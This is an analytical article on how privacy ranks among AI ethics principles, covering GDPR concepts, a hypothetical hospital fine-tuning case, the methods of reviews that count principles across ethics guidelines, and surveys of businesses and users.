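# How privacy ranks among AI ethics concerns, and what data governance requires over an AI system's life

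## What privacy, data protection and data governance mean in AI ethics

AI ethics is the study of how people ought to build and use artificial intelligence. Much of the field consists of published lists of principles, and most of those lists include privacy, usually alongside fairness, transparency, safety and accountability. AI systems learn from large collections of data, much of it about people, and a trained system can infer, repeat or expose things about them that they never meant to share. Privacy's weight relative to the other principles is less clear, since reviews of the lists have ranked it anywhere from fifth to joint first.

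Privacy is something people care about, data protection is a body of law, and data governance is work that organisations do, but writers on AI often don't distinguish between them.

Privacy is people's interest in controlling who knows what about them. Someone who reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend even if no law forbids it. Article 12 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 7 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protect privacy as a human right. Philosophers still disagree about whether privacy is valuable in itself or derives its value from something more basic, such as human dignity. Work on AI tends to use the word more narrowly. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), defines privacy as the protection of people's confidentiality, anonymity, informed consent and control over personal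 data.

Data protection is the set of legal rules on how organisations may process personal data, and the rights people have over that data. The EU Charter covers it in Article 8, separately from the article on private life. The main statute is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), which has applied since May 2018.

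Data governance is the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide what data it holds, how good that data is, who may use it and for what. Stanford HAI uses a near-synonym, "data stewardship", and illustrates it with a logistics firm that tracks where its route-planning datasets came from, limits access by job role and reviews the data before retraining its models. The firm could do all of this with only road distances and lorry weights, so data governance need not involve data about people.

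### A hospital and its patients' messages

An invented example makes the terms easier to understand. A hospital group in the EU has an archive of 200,000 messages that 50,000 patients sent to its clinics. It wants an AI system that sorts new messages by urgency and drafts replies for staff. It takes an existing language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce text) and trains it further on the archive, which engineers call fine-tuning. Once in use, the system also looks up the patient's current record when it drafts a reply.

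The model is trained on the hospital's old messages. The system also reads the current records every day, but they are never used in training.

Both are personal data, which the GDPR defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person. A person can be identifiable through a name, a number, location data or a combination of physical, economic or social facts, so a message without the name may still qualify if the rest of it points to one patient. The information does not have to be secret, so a doctor's office telephone number also counts. The messages also reveal people's health, which puts them among the special categories of data that EU law protects more strictly.

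If the hospital replaces names with codes and stores the key separately and securely, it has pseudonymised the messages. They remain personal data because the hospital can still identify the patients. Anonymisation goes further and leaves nobody identifiable.

"Processing", in the GDPR, covers nearly anything one can do with data, including storing it, consulting it and erasing it. The controller is the party that decides why and how to process the data, here the hospital group. A processor handles personal data on the controller's behalf, as a cloud company would if it ran the training on the hospital group's instructions. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems and general-purpose models, separately defines providers, which develop a system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. An organisation can have a role under each law, and its AI Act role does not determine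 its GDPR role.

### The GDPR's principles

Article 5 of the GDPR sets out what a controller owes people whenever it processes their data. In plain words:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have one of the six legal grounds for processing (a "lawful basis"), treat people fairly and be open with them about what is going on.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for specific, stated and legitimate purposes, and do not reuse it in ways that clash with them. Scientific research, statistics and archiving in the public interest do not count as a clash, provided safeguards are in place.
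- Data minimisation: use only the data that the purpose needs.
- Accuracy: keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date, and fix or erase what is wrong without delay.
- Storage limitation: do not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than the purpose requires. Research, statistics and public-interest archives again get more room.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against unauthorised use and against accidental loss or damage.
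- Accountability: take responsibility for all of the above, and be able to prove it.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission says in its *Principles of Data Protection* that complying with these principles is the first step for controllers in meeting their GDPR obligations. Legislators wrote the principles without language models in mind, and the hospital example shows where they are hard to apply. Patients sent their messages to get care, and training a model is a different purpose. It is also less clear how storage limits apply to a model that may have absorbed some of the messages than to a folder containing them.

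### Lawful processing that people still find intrusive

Suppose the hospital meets every legal requirement. It has a lawful basis, it has told its patients, and it keeps the archive secure. A patient who wrote to her doctor about her drinking may still object to her words being used as training material. Her complaint would be about privacy, and she could be right even if a data-protection authority found nothing to correct.

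Consent does not always close this gap. In the December 2018 draft of its ethics guidelines, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a body of independent advisers, observed that consumers online "give consent without consideration". It concluded that there was an ethical obligation to develop new and practical ways for people to give verified consent before AI identifies them automatically, for example by face recognition. An unthinking click is arguably not valid consent under the GDPR, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. That requirement does not fully solve the problem, because most people will never read the notice, however well lawyers draft it.

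The law partly addresses this problem through the principle of fairness. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, explains in its *Guidance for Risk Management of Artificial Intelligence systems* (2025) that processing is unfair if it is unjustifiably detrimental, unlawfully discriminatory, unexpected or misleading to the person concerned. A controller must also not go beyond what people can reasonably expect. A hospital that trained a system on its patients' data without warning them could therefore break the law even if it had a lawful basis. The fairness principle does not resolve the harder case, in which the hospital warned people, had good reasons and did them no measurable harm, but some of them still minded.

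The law can also change while the moral interest in privacy stays the same. In October 2026 the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed a common position on simplifying the EU's data-protection and privacy rules. According to Lexie White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, a report for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the governments want to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data and streamline the rules on AI training. The campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies. The agreement is a negotiating position, not yet law, and noyb is a party to the dispute. Whichever side is right, making some kind of AI training lawful would not by itself make the people whose data is used mind it any less.

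The GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activity, so a man who keeps copies of his sister's medical messages at home may invade her privacy without coming under the regulation. Data governance can also fail without any loss of privacy. If the urgency labels on the hospital's old messages are wrong, the model will learn to put the wrong patients first, even if no outsider sees the messages.

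### The stages of an AI system's life

Each of these obligations applies at particular times, and people who work on AI usually place them along a "lifecycle". In simple terms, an organisation plans a system, collects data, trains the model, tests it, uses it, changes it and retires it. The EDPS, drawing on the international standard ISO/IEC 22989, divides the lifecycle more finely into nine stages, shown below beside the hospital's work.

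| Stage | The EDPS's terms | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Inception and analysis | The hospital defines the problem and chooses a model |
| Data collection | Data acquisition and preparation | It gathers the 200,000 messages, checks them and puts them in a common format |
| Training | Development | It fine-tunes the model on the messages |
| Testing | Verification and validation | Staff check the rankings and draft replies on messages that the model has not seen |
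| Use | Deployment; operation and monitoring | The system sorts incoming messages and drafts replies from current records, while staff watch its performance |
| Change | Continuous validation; re-evaluation | Staff compare results with the risks they foresaw, and retrain or adjust |
| Retirement | Retirement | The hospital switches the system off and decides what happens to the archive and the model |

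Continuous validation applies only to systems that keep learning while in use, so the hospital's system may not need it. Re-evaluation applies more widely and makes the process repeat, because staff may discover risks that nobody identified at the start and include them in the next round of risk management.

Many organisations buy their AI instead of building it. A buyer writes the specification, chooses among offers, and takes part in the later stages from verification onward. The EDPS advises buyers to assess the risks before they commit any budget. The hospital is partly a buyer and partly a builder. Another company planned the original model and trained it on data the hospital has never seen, and the hospital then collects a smaller set of data and trains the model further.

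### Ethics guidelines and the Expert Group's three-part requirement

From about 2016, governments, companies and civil-society groups began to publish AI ethics guidelines. These are mostly short, non-binding documents that list a handful of principles and describe what each requires of developers. Their number grew quickly, and when SHERPA, an EU-funded research project on the ethics of AI and big data, searched for guidelines to build on, it found more than 70 and judged 25 of them suitable.

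With so many AI ethics guidelines in circulation, researchers began counting how many of them name each principle. A reviewer assembles a collection of documents (the guideline set), reads each one and decides whether a given passage counts as a mention of a principle such as privacy, a decision social scientists call coding. The counts depend on which documents are in the set and how the reviewer separates one principle from another.

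That line has shifted in the Expert Group's own guidelines. The European Commission set up the group in June 2018 in response to growing ethical questions about AI, according to Nathalie Smuha's *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The group's December 2018 draft listed "Data Governance" and "Respect for Privacy" separately among its ten requirements for trustworthy AI. It treated data governance chiefly as a matter of making systems work well. The group said developers should deal with biases in the data, keep images of the same person from appearing in both the training set and the test set, guard against malicious data and keep a record of what they feed into the system. It noted that developers should do this even where an organisation already handles the data in a way that preserves privacy.

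The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the final version, which appeared on 8 April 2019 after more than 500 comments on the draft. The final version had seven requirements instead of ten, and one of them combined privacy with data governance. The other six covered human oversight, technical safety, transparency, fairness, the good of society and the environment, and accountability. A reviewer who coded by headings would have counted two data-related principles in the December draft and one in the April version, although the same group wrote both.

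The merged requirement, "privacy and data governance", has three parts. The first, privacy and data protection, covers what the hospital's system learns and reveals about the 50,000 patients. The second, the quality and integrity of data, covers whether the messages and their labels are accurate and representative, and whether anyone has damaged or tampered with them. The third, access to data, covers who may open the archive or the live records, and under what conditions.

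The group justified the merger by presenting governance as a means to privacy. PANELFIT's *Privacy and data governance*, a later set of guidelines, places this passage under the same heading: "Prevention of harm to privacy also necessitates adequate data governance". The argument is convincing for access, since an archive that anyone can open does not protect privacy. It is weaker for quality, since wrong urgency labels would endanger patients' health just as much if every patient had agreed to publish every message.

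Later documents kept the grouping all the same. SHERPA based its seven requirements directly on the Expert Group's and kept "privacy and data governance" as one of them. Recital 27 of the AI Act, part of the law's explanatory preamble, restates the Expert Group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. Its definition of privacy and data governance covers compliance with privacy and data-protection rules and data of high quality and integrity, but not access. Recital 69 adds that the right to privacy and to the protection of personal data must hold throughout an AI system's lifecycle.

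Stanford HAI's 2026 framework separates the pair again, listing privacy and data stewardship as two dimensions of responsible AI. It cites the Expert Group's guidelines for both and puts quality, integrity and access control under stewardship. Its "privacy" therefore covers roughly the first of the Expert Group's three parts, so figures for HAI's privacy dimension and the Expert Group's combined category measure different things.

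## Where privacy stands in counts of AI ethics guidelines

The percentages reported in reviews of AI ethics guidelines don't show on their own whether privacy has gained ground. Reviews found it in 56% of documents in 2019 and 97% in 2020, and one from 2026 puts it at 100%. But the reviewers looked at different documents and had different rules for what counts as a mention, and the 100% isn't a share of documents.

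### How reviewers make a count

A count of AI ethics guidelines starts with choosing which documents to include. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, searched widely and chose 84. Their set includes general principles from companies such as Google and Microsoft, as well as a German report on automated driving, a paper on gender inclusion, and papers by the French, Norwegian and British data-protection authorities. Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, kept only 21 guidelines that he considered relevant to the international debate. He left out most national papers and company policies, and anything that dealt with only part of the subject.

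Fjeld, Achten and colleagues chose 36 prominent documents for *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Fjeld's team excluded texts about a single application, such as face recognition, according to Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues in *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2024). Corrêa's team aimed for a larger sample and collected 200 documents from 37 countries, using two public collections and web searches. *Ethics Without Teeth?* (2026) covers 54 declarations, 45 of them national and 9 from international bodies and initiatives such as the OECD, the G7 and the EU.

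Reviewers also coded the documents in different ways. Hagendorff counted an issue only if a guideline discussed it explicitly in a paragraph or more, with an exception for very short guidelines. Tidjon and Khomh (2022), in *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, searched for keywords instead and found 521 occurrences in principles from 29 countries. For *Ethics Without Teeth?*, a single researcher copied principles from the section of each declaration that lists them. Schiff and colleagues, who describe their review for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, had pairs of researchers read more than 4,000 pages from 112 documents.

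These rules can give different answers for the same text. A keyword search would pick up a single passing sentence about respecting users' privacy in a long guideline. Hagendorff would ignore it, and *Ethics Without Teeth?* would count it only if it appeared in the guideline's list of principles.

Guidelines also use many words for similar ideas, so reviewers group the terms into categories. Jobin and colleagues put more than a dozen terms under "justice and fairness", from equality and diversity to remedy and redress. Their "privacy" category has only two, "privacy" and "personal or private information", so a guideline has fewer ways to be counted as mentioning it.

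Last, the reviewer ranks the principles by the number of documents that contain each one. Privacy's rank therefore also depends on the other principles' counts. It could fall from second to fourth even if more documents contained it than before.

### Five reviews side by side

| Review | Documents | How the reviewers coded them | Privacy's share | Privacy's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobin and colleagues | 84, from a broad search | Terms merged into 11 principles | 47 of 84 (56%) | Fifth |
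| Hagendorff | 21 major, comprehensive guidelines | 22 issues; a passing mention usually does not count | 17 of 21 (81%); later papers give 77% | Joint first, with accountability and fairness |
| Fjeld and colleagues | 36 prominent documents | 47 narrow principles merged into eight themes | 97% | Joint second, with accountability, behind fairness (100%) |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 200, from 37 countries | 17 principles; one person made the final pass | 68.5% | Third to fifth |
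| *Ethics Without Teeth?* | 54 official declarations | Listed principles only; one coder | 50% in Europe, 88% in Asia | No overall rank |

Corrêa and colleagues collected 137 descriptions of privacy. If each came from a different document, 68.5% of their 200 documents described it. Privacy was among their five most cited principles but ranked third at best, because transparency was cited most and reliability reached 78%.

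Jobin and colleagues and Hagendorff both published in 2019, so the 25-point gap between the shares they reported can't be a trend. Fjeld and colleagues reported a share another 16 points higher in January 2020, but it isn't plausible that guideline writers around the world had changed their minds by then.

Privacy's share is more than 12 points higher in the review by Corrêa and colleagues, first published in a journal in 2023, than in the 2019 review by Jobin and colleagues. This is weak evidence of a rise after 2019, because the two reviews mostly cover documents from the same few years. Of the 200 documents in the Corrêa review, 129 date from 2017 to 2019, and 88% of those in the Jobin review came out after 2016.

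Figures also change as later papers repeat them. Both Corrêa and colleagues and *Ethics Without Teeth?* report that Hagendorff found privacy in 77% of 21 guidelines, but no whole number out of 21 comes to 77%. The figure would fit 17 out of 22, and *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) describes the published version of his paper as a comparison of 22 guidelines.

Two papers also give different summaries of Franzke's *An exploratory qualitative analysis of AI ethics guidelines* (2022), which covers 70 documents from 2017 to 2020. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* lists its leading principles as transparency, privacy and accountability, while *Ethics Without Teeth?* lists them as transparency, security and privacy. It is therefore better to cite a rank from the original review.

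### The documents that two reviews share

The reviews with the lowest and highest shares can be compared more directly, because some documents are in both sets. *Mapping AI Ethics*, a 2024 study by Gornet, Delarue and colleagues, collected 436 AI ethics documents and checked how far earlier collections overlapped. It found 20 documents that both Jobin's team and Fjeld's team had used.

That number is enough for a simple test. Suppose that both teams coded privacy in the same way.

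1. Fjeld's team found privacy in 97% of 36 documents, so at most one document lacks it. At least 19 of the 20 shared documents must therefore have it.
2. Jobin's team found privacy in 47 of 84 documents. If at least 19 of those are shared documents, at most 28 are not.
3. Jobin's set has 64 documents that Fjeld's team did not use. 28 out of 64 is 44%.

Under the same coding, then, privacy would appear in at least 95% of the shared documents and at most 44% of the rest of Jobin's set. The supposition may be wrong, of course. If the other 64 documents care about privacy as much as the shared ones do, the two teams must have coded differently. Either way, the gap between 56% and 97% comes from selection, coding or both. (Gornet and colleagues list 83 documents for Jobin and 37 for Fjeld, one off the published totals in each case. Using their numbers still gives 44%.)

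The same test works for the two reviews from 2019, which share 18 documents. Four of Hagendorff's 21 guidelines omit privacy, so at least 14 of the 18 shared documents include it. Therefore, at most 33 of the other 66 documents in Jobin's set, or 50%, include it.

The choice of documents probably explains a good part of this. A report on automated driving or a paper on gender inclusion has less reason to discuss privacy than a general list of principles, and Jobin's set contains several such texts. It also contains papers by data-protection authorities, which have more reason to discuss privacy, but only a few. Differences in coding may also matter, and comparing how the two teams coded the 20 shared documents would show how much.

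### How grouping moves privacy up or down

The reviews classify consent differently. Jobin and colleagues put it under "freedom and autonomy". Corrêa and colleagues connect informed consent to privacy, along with anonymity and data minimisation. Coggle's *Principled Artificial Intelligence Resource*, a user-made diagram of Fjeld's themes, also places consent under privacy, next to control over the use of data and the right to erasure. An instruction for hospitals to ask for patients' consent before training a model on their messages could therefore add to privacy's total in two of the reviews and to autonomy's in the third.

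Security is similarly hard to classify. Jobin's team counts it under "non-maleficence", the principle of doing no harm, while Saudi Arabia's AI ethics principles list "privacy and security" as one item, which a coder has to count as either one principle or two.

Privacy's rank also depends on how a reviewer groups the other principles. Hagendorff counted transparency (15 guidelines) and explainability (10) separately, while Jobin and colleagues merged them. Merged, Hagendorff's two categories would have appeared in between 15 and 21 guidelines, depending on how many had both, and any total above 17 would have pushed privacy out of joint first place. Tidjon and Khomh split categories further, counting fairness, justice, equity, bias and non-discrimination as five separate keywords, which makes fairness less likely to rank first. Transparency led their count, and privacy was among the principles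 shared by the most countries.

Some guidelines themselves group privacy under a broader principle. The OECD's AI principles, which many governments have adopted, place it under human rights. The 2019 heading for that principle was "Human-centred values and fairness", and the OECD added privacy to the heading in May 2024. The World Health Organization's principles for AI in health place privacy under autonomy. Both versions of the OECD principles and the WHO's cover privacy in the text below the headings, but a reviewer who counts only headings would find it only in the current OECD version.

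The appendix to *Ethics Without Teeth?* lists privacy and data protection among the OECD's principles. Its entry for Brazil's national AI plan lists five principles, which the paper describes as aligned with the OECD's, but privacy isn't one of them. If Brazil did adopt the OECD's principles, it adopted the part about privacy too, even though the entry omits it.

### Who wrote the documents

Governments and companies give privacy different weight, so a reviewer can also change the result of a count by including more guidelines from one or the other. Zeng and colleagues counted keywords in AI principles and compared the counts by type of issuer. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, privacy was among the top themes for governments and for academic and non-profit bodies, while companies mentioned privacy and security much less.

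A hypothetical case shows how much the mix of issuers can matter. Suppose privacy always appears in 80% of government documents and 50% of company documents. In a set with 30% government and 70% company documents, privacy would appear in 59% overall. In a later set with those proportions reversed, it would appear in 71%. That 12-point rise is about the same as the difference between Jobin's review and Corrêa's, yet neither group has become more likely to include privacy.

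The pattern among issuers isn't settled either. In Corrêa's larger set, the leading principle was transparency for governments (89.5%), reliability for companies (87.5%) and fairness for civil-society groups (88.2%). Governments may write a great deal about privacy even though slightly more of them mention transparency at least once, so privacy could rank higher in a count of words than in a count of documents.

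### The 100% in the 2026 study

The results section of *Ethics Without Teeth?* reports that privacy appears in 50% of European declarations, 88% of Asian ones and nearly 70% of those from international bodies. The abstract, however, gives "universal adoption" of privacy (100%), which a reader would naturally take to mean that all 54 declarations include it.

The two sets of figures measure different things. A principle counted as "dominant" in a region if it appeared in more than half of that region's declarations. The percentages in the abstract are the share of the four regions where a principle was dominant, so 100% means all four and the 75% for transparency means three. A principle could score 100% on this measure even if almost half of all declarations left it out.

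Even on that definition, the result doesn't quite work. Europe's reported share is exactly 50%, which is not more than half.

The appendix raises further doubts because it has 42 entries, not 54, and they don't match the reported percentages. Privacy or data protection appears in five of the eight European entries (63%, not the reported 50%) and three of the eight Asian ones (38%, not the reported 88%). A generous coder might also count Singapore's "data governance" and Indonesia's reference to the OECD principles, but that would bring the Asian total to only five of eight. Across the whole appendix, 26 of 42 entries (62%) include privacy or data protection.

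That is lower than Corrêa's 68.5% and a little higher than Jobin's 56%. It doesn't show that privacy has declined or recovered, because it counts official declarations, while the earlier reviews covered a mixture of documents. But it does mean that the most striking number can no longer be used as evidence of a rise.

### The reported 37% rise in mentions

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (Du, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on AI governance, reports that mentions of privacy and data protection increased by 37% between 2018 and 2023. The figure has several problems as evidence of change over time.

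The count covers only the EU. Du says it is based on the EU's AI ethics guidelines and the AI Act. The Expert Group wrote its guidelines in 2018 and 2019, and the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, so these texts can't provide a figure for every year. The count also compares voluntary guidelines with a long law, which serve different purposes.

Du counted mentions, and longer texts contain more mentions of nearly everything. If the later text were twice as long as the earlier one, a 37% rise in mentions would mean that privacy came up almost a third less often per page. Du gives no yearly counts or text lengths with the percentage, so readers can't correct for length.

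The dissertation's own figures don't show privacy moving ahead of other principles either. Over the same period, mentions of fairness rose by 45% and mentions of transparency by 28%, so privacy would have gained on transparency but lost ground to fairness.

The numbers themselves are also open to doubt. In the matching table for the United States, the shares of the different principles add up to 107%. A section on technical standards ends with "Let me know if you need adjustments to specific sections," which looks like leftover chatbot output. The privacy percentage has no visible data behind it, and in a document with these faults it shouldn't be treated as evidence, though the faults don't prove that anyone made it up.

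### What a sound test of the trend would need

In 2024 Gornet and colleagues wrote that they knew of no analysis of whether some principles appear mainly in older documents and others in newer ones. Corrêa and colleagues do briefly describe changes by year. Fairness, reliability and dignity led in 2014. Accountability, beneficence and privacy got more attention in 2016, accountability was the main concern in 2017, and transparency was in 2018. If anything, this suggests that attention to privacy peaked early. But different organisations published in each year, and only 71 of the 200 documents fall outside 2017 to 2019, so the figures for the early years must be based on very few texts.

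A better study would follow the same issuers over time. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) does this for one company, tracking ethics-related words in OpenAI's web articles from 2015 to 2025. Mentions of safety peaked at nearly 700, while "ethics" stayed rare. Because all the articles come from one publisher, a change in the mix of issuers can't explain the result. But a company that publishes more articles will use most words more often, and OpenAI also changed how it tagged its articles.

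Some AI ethics guidelines exist in more than one version, and comparing each version with the one before it would show more about change than counting them all in one total. The Expert Group published a draft and a final text. The engineers' association IEEE issued versions of *Ethically Aligned Design* in 2016 and 2019, and the AI Now Institute, a research group, published reports in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Hagendorff's set includes both IEEE versions and all three AI Now reports, but he counted them as separate entries in one total.

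The researchers would need one set of coding rules for every period, and at least two coders who don't know when each document came out. They should also report how well the coders agree. Gornet and colleagues reported a score of 0.71 for decisions about which documents to include, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Deciding whether a passage is "about privacy" is arguably harder. Coding consent, security, data quality and access separately, and merging them only at the end, would let readers redo the ranking with a different grouping.

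Counting the documents that mention privacy may no longer be enough, because in Fjeld's set 97% already did, all but one document. A study could instead measure how much of each text deals with privacy, or whether the text asks for anything specific. Corrêa and colleagues noticed that many documents call privacy essential but only a few define good practice, for example by requiring data minimisation. An increase in such definitions would be a real change that a simple count would miss.

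The results should also appear separately for governments, companies and other issuers, and there have to be enough documents. Suppose that privacy appears in 56% of 50 documents from one period and 68% of 50 documents from a later one. If both sets were random samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.56 × 0.44 / 50 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 50) ≈ 0.19,

or 19 points either way. A 12-point rise could easily be chance. Getting the margin down to 12 points would take about 125 documents from each period. Even in 2018, the busiest year in Corrêa's set, there were only 61.

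## How organisations, the public and researchers rank privacy

Surveys and counts of research papers differ on privacy as much as counts of guidelines do. One survey of businesses found that concern about privacy was rising, while another found that it was falling. Privacy ranked first in one experiment with users and seventh in another. Researchers publish far more papers about privacy than they did in 2019, but they publish even more about safety, fairness and transparency.

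### Two surveys of businesses

Stanford HAI's annual AI Index report has published two surveys of how businesses see the risks of AI. The newer one was run with the consulting firm McKinsey. Its first round, in 2024, asked 759 respondents from more than 30 countries, none of them in China, which AI risks were relevant to their organisation and which it was actively mitigating.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the share of survey respondents who called personal privacy a relevant risk fell from 60% in 2024 to 54% in the second round. Privacy dropped from a tie for third place with inaccuracy to fourth, behind inaccuracy (74%), cybersecurity (72%) and regulatory compliance (63%).

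Stanford HAI dates the second round to 2025. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) calls the same round the 2026 survey and says it ran from December 2025 to January 2026, with about 500 organisations.

Privacy's six-point fall is small for samples of this size. The 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 5.6 points if both rounds had been random samples, but they weren't, and the second round covered people responsible for AI governance, risk or investment. Of the 13 risks listed in both rounds, respondents chose eight less often in the second, including damage to reputation (down eight points) and infringement of intellectual property (down six). The second list also had two new options, and 44% of respondents chose one of them, unintended actions by AI systems. Some of them may have worried about privacy as much as before but been more concerned about this newer risk.

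In the second round, 44% of organisations were actively mitigating privacy risks, down from 46% in the first. McKinsey describes the gap between seeing a risk and acting on it as "especially pronounced" for intellectual property and personal privacy. The printed figures don't really support this for privacy, where the gap was 10 points, down from 14. The gap was the same for regulatory compliance and one point wider for cybersecurity.

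Respondents also reported which rules influence decisions about responsible AI. The GDPR came first both times, but its share fell from 65% to 60%, while the AI Act's rose from 41% to 43%. Of two new options, 36% chose ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and 33% chose the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST. The GDPR's fall is weak evidence of less concern for privacy, because a company that built its procedures in 2018 may still follow them without thinking of the regulation as an influence.

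Privacy ranked higher in the older survey, for which Stanford researchers and the consulting firm Accenture questioned more than 1,000 large organisations in February and March 2024. Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, reports that respondents could tick any of 14 risks and that "privacy and data governance" came first, with 51%. Organisations in Europe (56%) and Asia (55%) ticked it more often than those in North America (42%). Of the five risks that Reuel charts, only fairness got fewer ticks than privacy in North America. The researchers repeated the survey a year later, and Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, reports that privacy still came first, with 65%.

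| | Stanford and Accenture | AI Index and McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | Revenue of at least $500 million, 20 countries | Small and large, over 30 countries in the first round, not China |
| First round | February–March 2024, over 1,000 | 2024, 759 |
| Second round | January–February 2025, 1,500 | December 2025–January 2026, about 500 |
| What they could tick | Privacy and data risks, including leaks and use of data without consent | Personal or individual privacy |
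| Share that ticked it | 51%, then 65% | 60%, then 54% |
| Rank | First both times | Joint third, then fourth |

Both questions ask which risks are relevant and allow several answers, but the results aren't comparable because Accenture's category is wider. A company worried about training a model on a supplier's sales figures without permission could select it, even though no personal data is involved. A reader who took one figure from each edition of the AI Index could get 51%, 60% and 54%, but the apparent rise and fall would come partly from the switch between surveys.

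Comparing each survey with its own earlier round is safer. Both results could be right, because the Accenture survey ended in early 2025 and the McKinsey survey continued for almost another year, so concern might have peaked in between. But the rise in the Accenture survey wasn't specific to privacy, because most risks were selected more often in 2025. Reliability rose from 45% to 59%, and privacy's lead over it stayed at six points.

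Some surveys combine privacy with other risks. Cybersecurity Dive reports that three-quarters of senior leaders at large corporations told the consulting firm KPMG they were worried about "cybersecurity and privacy risk" from AI tools. In the McKinsey survey those two risks were 18 points apart, so the combined figure could mostly reflect concern about cybersecurity.

### Why ticking and choosing give different orders

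People who judge each item separately can call everything important, but a forced choice makes them prioritise. Suppose the hospital asks 100 patients what matters to them in its message-sorting system. When they can tick as many items as they like, 90 tick privacy and 85 tick safety. When they have to pick one, 60 pick safety and 25 pick privacy. Privacy ranks first by one method and second by the other, even though the patients' views haven't changed.

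In a 2025 Ipsos poll of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, 79% agreed that products using AI should have to disclose it, more than agreed with any other statement in the poll (Stanford HAI, *Public Opinion*, 2026). But when Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues (2024), in *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems*, made people choose between principles, telling users about the AI came last of 11 items. Asking people to choose between principles, rather than whether they agree with a statement, probably explains a good part of this contrast, but it may not explain all of it because the two groups of people were very different.

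Forced choice shows only how the items on a list rank against each other, so privacy could fall in the ranking even if everyone cared about it more than before.

### What users choose

Fernholz's team surveyed 225 people in Germany in 2021, more than half of them students. Each person thought about one use of AI: hiring, predictive policing, self-driving cars or hospital robots. They then saw 11 sets of five statements and marked the most and least important in each. A statement's score is how often people marked it most important minus how often they marked it least important.

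Human safety came first, with a score of 317. Privacy came seventh, with 134 "most" votes and 143 "least" votes, for a score of −9. The statement that an AI system's data should be correct and complete came just above privacy, at −8. These two statements roughly match the first two parts of the EU Expert Group's "privacy and data governance".

Privacy's rank varied with the setting, from fourth for hiring to seventh for hospital robots and eighth for policing and cars. It also depended on grouping, as it does in guideline counts. The 11 statements represent five principles, with four statements for transparency and one for privacy. Privacy comes last of the five if each principle takes the score of its best statement, but third if each takes the average of its statements, because some of the transparency statements scored very badly.

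The same researchers also applied Jobin's categories to 43 AI ethics guidelines from 2019 and 2020. Privacy appeared in 81% of them, compared with 56% in the original review, but it still ranked fifth because every other principle's share had also risen.

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) got a very different order in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*. They recruited 829 people online in the United States, China, Germany and Australia and assigned each person one setting: medical care, a bank loan or education. Participants chose 11 times between two imaginary AI systems. Each system came with four of Jobin's 11 principles, so a person might have to give up privacy to get fairness. The researchers used these choices to estimate a score for each principle.

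Privacy came first (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Solidarity was the baseline, at 0. In the researchers' model, the chance that someone prefers one system to the other is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)),

where d is the difference between the two systems' total scores. If the systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other solidarity, d is 0.226 and about 56% of people would choose privacy. Against fairness, it would win by only 51% to 49%.

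The average also hides large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups by their pattern of choices:

- The largest group (47%) showed almost no preference for any principle, apart from a weak one for responsibility.
- The next largest (32%) valued nearly all of them, with fairness first and privacy fourth.
- A "privacy-centric" group (13%) wanted privacy far more than anything else.
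- The smallest (8%) mostly wanted systems that do no harm.

Privacy therefore came first only in a group of about one in eight people, whose strong preference did much to lift the overall result.

Results also varied by country and setting. Privacy's score was 0.372 in Australia but 0.076 in China, where it came fifth. Fairness ranked highest for bank loans, while people gave more weight to avoiding harm in medical care. This suggests that the hospital's patients might care more about having their urgency ranked correctly than about keeping their messages private. However, the participants were online volunteers, who don't represent whole countries, and about half were under 35.

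Neither experiment can show a trend, because each ran only once. The Ipsos polls repeat their questions, and about 50% of respondents in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025 trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data. These results are nearly flat, although the set of countries has changed over the years. The polls also measure trust, not how important people consider privacy. People might trust companies more because the companies had improved or because they had stopped worrying about privacy.

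Experts may rank the principles differently from the public. Fernholz and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Jakesch and colleagues that found large differences between the priorities of the public and those of AI practitioners. Stanford HAI's comparison of experts and the US public doesn't show how either group ranks privacy, because it covers views on whether AI will benefit ten areas of life, such as medical care and elections, and privacy isn't one of them.

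### Papers at six AI conferences

Publication counts also suggest which topics researchers consider worth studying. The AI Index searches the papers accepted at six leading AI conferences for keywords related to responsible AI and sorts them into four topics. Privacy and data governance grew fastest in 2025, by 33%, compared with 23% for security and safety, 14% for transparency and 13% for fairness. It was still the smallest topic, with 248 papers, compared with 641 on security and safety, 462 on fairness and 405 on transparency.

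Part of the 33% growth in privacy papers is a recovery, because the number had fallen from 213 in 2023 to 186 in 2024. From 2023 to 2025, privacy papers increased by 16%, while papers on fairness and papers on security and safety each more than doubled.

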